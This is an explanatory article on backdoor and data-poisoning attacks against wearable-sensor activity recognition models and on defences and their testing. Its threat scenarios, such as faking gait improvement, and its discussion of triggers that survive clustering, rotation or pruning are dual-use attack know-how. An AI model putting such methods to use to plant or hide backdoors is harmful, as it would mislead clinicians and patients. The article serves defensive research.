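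Faking rehabilitation exercises would take fewer false labels. A physiotherapist might want to know whether a patient did 20 knee bends at home, and faking them with 20 twists would be less tiring. But the patient could also hold the sensor and move it up and down, and has a reason not to cheat because the exercises are supposed to help. A clinic that is paid when patients complete their exercises might have a stronger motive, but if it runs the software, it could edit the records instead.

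In clinical gait assessment, the doctor uses a number, such as walking speed, and the activity label only determines which windows are used to calculate it. Suppose a patient's recording has 60 windows of walking at 1.0 metre per second and 40 at 0.5, for an average of 0.8. If a backdoor made the model label 30 of the slow windows "standing", the software would leave them out and the average would rise to 0.93, so the patient would wrongly appear to have improved.

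A patient who wants to seem less mobile, perhaps to support a disability claim, can do so without a backdoor by walking slowly. Seeming more mobile is harder, although the patient could lend the device to someone healthier. A company that is testing a treatment and also supplies the model might gain more from a backdoor, and a patient's dragging foot could serve as the trigger. The errors might look like the usual confusion between slow steps and standing. A clinician could check the result by timing the patient over a ten-metre walk.

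## Detecting and removing a backdoor

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in the sensor signals the model receives during use. A company that collected its own recordings can check all three, but one that bought a trained model has no training data to inspect. In federated learning, the server can only screen the updates that devices send.

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* that researchers have worked much more on planting backdoors in time series than on finding them. *TimeGuard* (2026) also describes defences for time series as largely underexplored. Most existing methods come from image recognition and rely on assumptions that motion data may not meet.

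### Clustering the training data

Activation clustering relies on poisoned examples reaching their label by a different route from honest ones. Suppose that 74 UCI HAR windows of walking carry a trigger and the label "sitting". The trained network labels real sitting windows "sitting" because they are still, and the other 74 because of the trigger. The values inside the network, called activations, should therefore differ even though the output is the same. The developer proceeds as follows:

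1. Run every training window labelled "sitting" through the trained model.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer and compress them to a few numbers per window.
3. Divide the windows into two clusters with k-means, a standard grouping method.
4. If the clusters are clearly separate, inspect the recordings in the smaller one.
5. Remove or relabel the poisoned windows and retrain.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is a backdoor, so the developer has to judge whether the split indicates one. This is difficult with motion data because clean recordings also form groups. The 74 poisoned windows would make up about 6% of the "sitting" class and an average training volunteer contributes about 5%, so a small, separate cluster could be the poisoned windows or the recordings of one volunteer who slouches.

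Inspecting the recordings would settle this case, since walking has far more rapid movement than sitting. Inspection would help less with clean-label poisoning, where the suspicious windows do show someone sitting. Those windows may not form a separate cluster, because they contain the usual signs of sitting as well as the trigger.

### Unlearning what the model learned too easily

Unlearning tries to remove the link between the trigger and the label without training a new model from scratch. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, describe an earlier method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, that has two stages. The developer first trains the model for a few rounds and sets aside a small number of examples with the lowest error. Training then continues with the loss

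total loss = error on the remaining examples − error on the suspected examples

Because of the minus sign, training now pushes the model away from the labels of the suspected examples.

The method relies on a model learning a trigger faster than the real task. That is plausible for a fixed software trigger, but some real activities are also very easy to learn. When someone with a phone at the waist lies down, gravity shifts to a different sensor axis, which a network can learn quickly. Unlearning the windows that record this activity would make the model worse at recognizing it.

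Jiang and colleagues' own method, E2ABL, attaches a second, temporary output to the network's early layers. After a short warm-up, it treats the 20% of examples whose error fell fastest as suspects, trains the temporary output on them and tries to correct their labels for training the main output. Jiang and colleagues chose 20% because they assume the attacker has poisoned less than that share of the data. In a dataset with six equal classes, an easily learned class such as "lying down" makes up 17% of windows and could fill most of the suspect group. They acknowledge that easy clean examples end up there, which is why the label correction matters.

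"End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series" reports that its method, E2ABL, improves on existing defences for both kinds of data, and calls it the first backdoor defence for time-series models. A clean-label movement trigger would be a harder test. A window of someone sitting and twisting a wrist is probably no easier to learn than an ordinary sitting window, so the model's error on it may not fall unusually fast.

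### TrojanTime's unlearning results

Dong and colleagues tested another form of unlearning against their TrojanTime attack. They noticed that triggered recordings produced stronger responses in the network's later layers than clean recordings did. Their defence ranks recordings by the strength of that response, treats the top 5% as poisoned and unlearns them over 20 rounds of training. In their experiments, unlearning the top 5% was enough when 10% of the recordings were poisoned.

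The table shows averages over two networks and three triggers.

| Dataset | Contents | Attack success before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | Heartbeats | 74.9% → 15.1% | 93.6% → 93.1% |
| TwoPatterns | Artificial curves | 48.6% → 2.5% | 86.1% → 93.6% |
| Coffee | Spectra of coffee samples | 76.9% → 29.5% | 83.9% → 54.2% |
| BirdChicken | Outlines of birds and chickens | 93.3% → 53.3% | 70.8% → 70.0% |

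The results for ECG5000 and TwoPatterns are good. On BirdChicken, the trigger still works more than half the time, and its success rate rose from 60% to 90% for one combination of network and trigger. Dong and colleagues attribute some of the failures to datasets with only about 20 training recordings.

On the Coffee dataset, the defence seems to have broken some of the classifiers. The percentages imply 28 test recordings, 13 of them outside the target class. A classifier that never predicted the target class would therefore score 13/28, or 46.4%, on clean data and 0% for attack success. For two of the three triggers, the LSTM-based network had exactly these scores after unlearning, although it had classified every clean recording correctly before the defence.

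None of these datasets closely resembles activity recognition data. ECG5000 also records signals from the body, but each recording has one channel and contains a single heartbeat, whereas a UCI HAR window has nine channels and can start at any point in a step. Vigorous activities might also produce strong responses in the later layers, and the top 5% could then be mostly jogging.

It is also unclear how a victim of TrojanTime would use this defence, which needs some triggered recordings to unlearn. The attacker alters a finished model and leaves no poisoned recordings behind, and Dong and colleagues don't explain where the defender would get triggered ones.

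### Leaving people out and rotating the recordings

Motion datasets usually record who supplied each window, so a developer can retrain the model without one contributor's data and test it on that person's recordings. If the contributor labelled walks with a double twist as "lying down", the retrained model should classify them as "walking", while the original model, which learned the trigger, will classify them as "lying down". The developer can then look for a shared feature in the windows where the two models disagree.

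An honest contributor with an unusual gait would also cause disagreements, so the developer shouldn't delete someone's data on this evidence alone. Clean-label poisoning causes few disagreements, because both models should classify a sitting window as sitting whether or not it contains a twist. An attacker with two accounts can also hide the effect, because removing one account's data leaves the other's poisoned windows in the training data.

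Retraining the model without each of UCI HAR's 21 training volunteers in turn takes 21 extra runs. With 30,000 contributors, a developer could leave out 300 people at a time, which takes 100 runs, and then search within any suspicious group.

In *Countermeasures against Data Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs*, a master's thesis presentation, Maisuria (2024) leaves out groups of sensors rather than people. The method calculates how the model would change without each group, flags groups whose data repeatedly change the model in an unusual direction, and excludes outliers from the update. Maisuria reports that the method found the hacked sensors in data from a water-treatment plant, though training took a long time. The attack used no trigger and was meant to worsen the model's overall performance.

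A developer can also rotate each training window by a random angle, as though the wearer had put the device on differently. This spreads a software trigger that the attacker placed on one channel across several. The developer has to apply the same rotation to the accelerometer and gyroscope readings, or they will be inconsistent with each other.

Rotations that cover every direction make activity recognition harder because they remove the main difference between standing and lying still, which is the axis on which a steady 9.81 m/s² appears. Rotations of up to 30 degrees would preserve that difference, but they also leave most of the trigger on its original axis. An attacker could avoid the defence with a trigger that changes the total acceleration, which rotation doesn't change. A double twist would probably survive too, because the total rate of rotation doesn't depend on the device's orientation.

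### Pruning the finished model

A developer who has the model and some clean recordings, but not the original training data, can try pruning. A common version has four steps:

1. Run the clean recordings through the model and measure how active each neuron is.
2. Remove the least active neurons by setting their weights to zero.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean data starts to fall.
4. Train briefly on clean data to repair the damage.

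The assumption is that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary data rarely activates. The filter in the earlier four-reading example fits this assumption because it outputs nothing for the ordinary walking window. The developer would therefore remove it early, and the model would label the triggered window "walking" again.

In the 2022 gesture experiment, removing neurons almost eliminated a fixed trigger's effect. This result is the best evidence that this kind of defence can work on movement data, although the researchers chose which neurons to remove by how sensitive they were to disturbance.

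Rare activities make pruning risky. If the clean recordings contain no falls, the neurons that detect falls may be inactive, and the developer could remove them along with the backdoor. Accuracy on the clean recordings wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the trigger is a movement and the model also recognises hand gestures, pruning could instead leave the backdoor in place, because neurons that respond to a double twist may be needed for other wrist movements.

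### Chathoth and Lee's defence tests

Chathoth and Lee tried three defences against their trigger generator and concluded that they were largely ineffective.

The clustering test used clean and triggered UCI HAR windows that the classifier assigned to the same target class. K-means didn't separate the two kinds, and the triggered windows were spread across both clusters.

Pruning set some of the UCI HAR classifier's weights to zero, either layer by layer or across the whole network. The reported amount was 0.5, presumably half the weights. The attack success rate stayed at 0.98 with both methods, while clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.9% with layer-by-layer pruning and to 93.9% with whole-network pruning.

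The third defence was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on altered inputs with their correct labels. Chathoth and Lee tested this on gait data. The retrained classifier was 94.12% accurate on samples from the original generator, so it largely resisted that attack. But when they trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, the new attack succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% for the original.

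The attack is evasion and the classifier contained no backdoor, so the clustering and pruning results don't show that backdoor defences fail on motion data. Clustering had no poisoned training windows to find, and no neurons had learned a trigger that pruning could remove. The generator also makes windows look like the target class to the classifier, so it isn't surprising that they mixed with real ones in the last hidden layer.

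The adversarial-training result on evasion shows that a defence can stop a fixed attacker and still fail against one who adapts to it.

Chathoth and Lee could have run a real test by poisoning a classifier with their zeroing pattern. If the pattern worked, they could then have measured how well it still worked after clustering or pruning.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from image recognition, searches the finished model for a trigger. In simplified form, the developer does the following for each label t:

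1. Take clean windows of other activities.
2. Find one pattern d that makes the model answer t for nearly all of them when added, while keeping d as small as possible.
3. Record the size of d.

A label that needs a much smaller pattern than the others is suspicious, because a backdoor lets a small change produce that label. If five activities need patterns of size 40 to 60 and "sitting" needs only 8, the developer has probably found something close to a trigger. Retraining the model on clean windows that have the pattern added but keep their correct labels can then weaken the backdoor.

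Comparing the sizes of the smallest triggers found for each label works best when there are many labels and the real trigger is small and fixed. In a six-activity model, each size can be compared with only five others, and some activities are naturally closer together than others. In a two-class fall detector, one size will almost always be smaller than the other, so the difference means little by itself. A movement trigger is neither small nor fixed, and the search would select any smaller pattern that produced the same label, including one that exploits an ordinary weakness of the model.

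In 2025, more than 200 teams entered a European Space Agency competition to reconstruct triggers. Kotowski and colleagues gave them 45 models that forecast spacecraft readings, each with a different hidden trigger. Every trigger spanned three channels and 75 readings, which would be a 1.5-second movement on an accelerometer that takes 50 readings a second. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), an earlier description of the competition, explains that the baseline was Neural Cleanse, which wasn't designed for time series.

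The teams had more help than the buyer of an activity model normally would. They had clean data and a clean version of the model, and they knew the trigger's length and that each poisoned model would repeat the trigger's shape in its forecast. An activity model outputs only a label or a score for each activity, which gives much less information about the trigger's shape.

A clean version of the model would still help detect a backdoor in activity recognition. A developer who sends a model to a contractor for further training could run the same trigger search on the model before and after that training. A small pattern that changes the predictions of only the returned model would be good evidence of tampering.

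### Checking the incoming signal against physics

A service that can inspect only the incoming signal can reject readings that no person could produce. Simple limits on acceleration and rotation would catch crude edits, but attackers can easily stay within them. The ±2 m/s² trigger in the four-reading example is much weaker than a hard footstep.

A stronger check compares the gyroscope with the accelerometer. If the gyroscope records 3 radians per second for half a second, the device has turned 1.5 radians, or about 86 degrees. If the forearm is level, gravity should shift almost completely from one accelerometer axis to another. An attacker who edits only one sensor's data, or copies a twist recorded in one posture into a recording made in another, will often break this relationship. The check is less precise during vigorous movement, when the accelerometer can't cleanly separate gravity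 from the device's own acceleration.

### Comparing sensors on the same body

When a person wears several devices, the developer can also check them against each other, because an attacker may control only one. The research on this studies evasion attacks on models with no planted backdoor.

*Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* tested its attack through a hacked ankle sensor on MHealth recordings, which also cover the chest and right wrist. When the attacker prepared the attack with accurate data from the other sensors, more than half of the attempts succeeded even for the most difficult pair of activities. With poorer estimates of that data, fewer attempts succeeded overall, although some pairs remained easy to attack. The paper suggests looking for contradictions between the hacked sensor and the others, but doesn't test this.

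The same laboratory tested the idea in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023), a preprint that Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2024) later published in a journal. They trained a model with randomly chosen inputs missing, so that it could still classify activities when they removed a device. The system compares the model's prediction using all three devices with its predictions when it leaves out each device in turn.

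Suppose the full model gives "sitting" a score of 0.9 while someone is walking. Removing either the wrist or the chest sensor leaves the score at 0.9, but removing the ankle sensor lowers it to 0.1. The system then marks the ankle sensor as suspicious and can continue with the other two.

In the preprint's experiments, the system identified 92% of the compromised sensors, and 72% of the sensors it marked were compromised. It had trouble when the other sensors couldn't distinguish the real activity from the one the attacker wanted the model to report. For example, when an attacker used the wrist sensor to turn "standing" into "sitting", the system identified that sensor 79% of the time. The data came from ten people, and the attacks targeted two whose recordings weren't used for training.

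The preprint reports that the system can miss fewer than 3% of attacks with a false alarm rate of no more than 6%, but that false alarm rate may still be too high for everyday use. Each window lasts ten seconds, so a 16-hour day contains 5,760 non-overlapping windows, and a 6% rate would produce about 350 false alarms. To reduce these, the developer would have to require several alarms in a row, which would let short attacks through.

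*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a preprint on evasion that also uses MHealth, gives some further support for using several sensors. Attacks on a single group of sensors succeeded 96% of the time, but only 28–42% transferred from one sensor to another.

The same comparison could plausibly expose a software backdoor whose trigger appears on one device. Removing that device removes the trigger, so the label should change back. But nobody poisoned the training data in these studies, so they don't show how a model that had learned a trigger would behave.

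### Why a performed movement gets through

A wearer who performs the trigger passes the physical checks because the signals all come from one real body and so agree with each other. If the wearer twists a wrist while walking, the watch's gyroscope and accelerometer both record the turn, and the chest and ankle sensors record walking, just as they would if the wearer were checking the time.

Comparing labels with and without each device's data might still catch a wrist-twist trigger. If the model outputs "lying down" only when it receives the watch data, the system will mark the watch as suspicious. But anyone who examined the watch would find it working properly and might dismiss the alarm. A double-stamp trigger would be harder to catch because several devices can record it at once, so the model may still output the false label when any one of them is removed. Someone who wears only a watch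 has no other device to compare it with.

A developer is therefore more likely to catch a movement trigger in the training data or the finished model than in the incoming signal.

### How to test a defence

A useful test should measure whether the defence removes the backdoor, what it costs ordinary users, and whether an attacker can get around it.

1. **Separate the people.** One group supplies the training data, including the attacker's contribution. A second supplies the clean recordings that the defence needs for pruning or retraining. A third, absent from both, supplies the test data.
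2. **Train models with and without the poison.** Apply the defence to both, and repeat the training several times. If the defence reports a backdoor in a clean model, that is a false alarm.
3. **Report both controls.** Measure the attack success rate, the no-trigger baseline and the clean-model control before and after the defence.
4. **Report errors for each activity and each person.** Overall accuracy could hide a pruned model that no longer detects falls, or one that fails for a person with a walking frame.
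5. **Count accidental activations per day.** Do this in everyday wear, and for checks on the incoming signal, count false alarms as well.
6. **Let the attacker adapt.** Tell the attacker how the defence works and allow them to redesign the trigger and the poisoned data.

The invented figures below show why the controls matter. Each is the percentage of windows from other activities that the model assigns to the target class.

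| Measurement | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, trigger present (ASR) | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Poisoned model, no trigger (baseline) | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Clean model, trigger present (control) | 4 | 4 | 18 |

Both defences reduce attack success to 20%. Defence A leaves a weakened backdoor, and the trigger still accounts for about 16 of those 20 percentage points. Defence B removes nearly all of the trigger's effect, but the model mislabels about a fifth of ordinary windows from other activities, so it may be unusable.

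The adaptive attacker should try whatever the defence handles worst. That could be clean-label poisoning against clustering, or a trigger based on total acceleration against random rotation. If the defence compares devices, the attacker could choose a movement that affects all of them. The preprint on locating compromised sensors cites Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed all ten evasion detectors they examined once the attacker knew how each one worked. The preprint's own experiments trained the attacker to fool the classifier with all sensors present, but not to keep the classifier's answers consistent when a sensor was removed.
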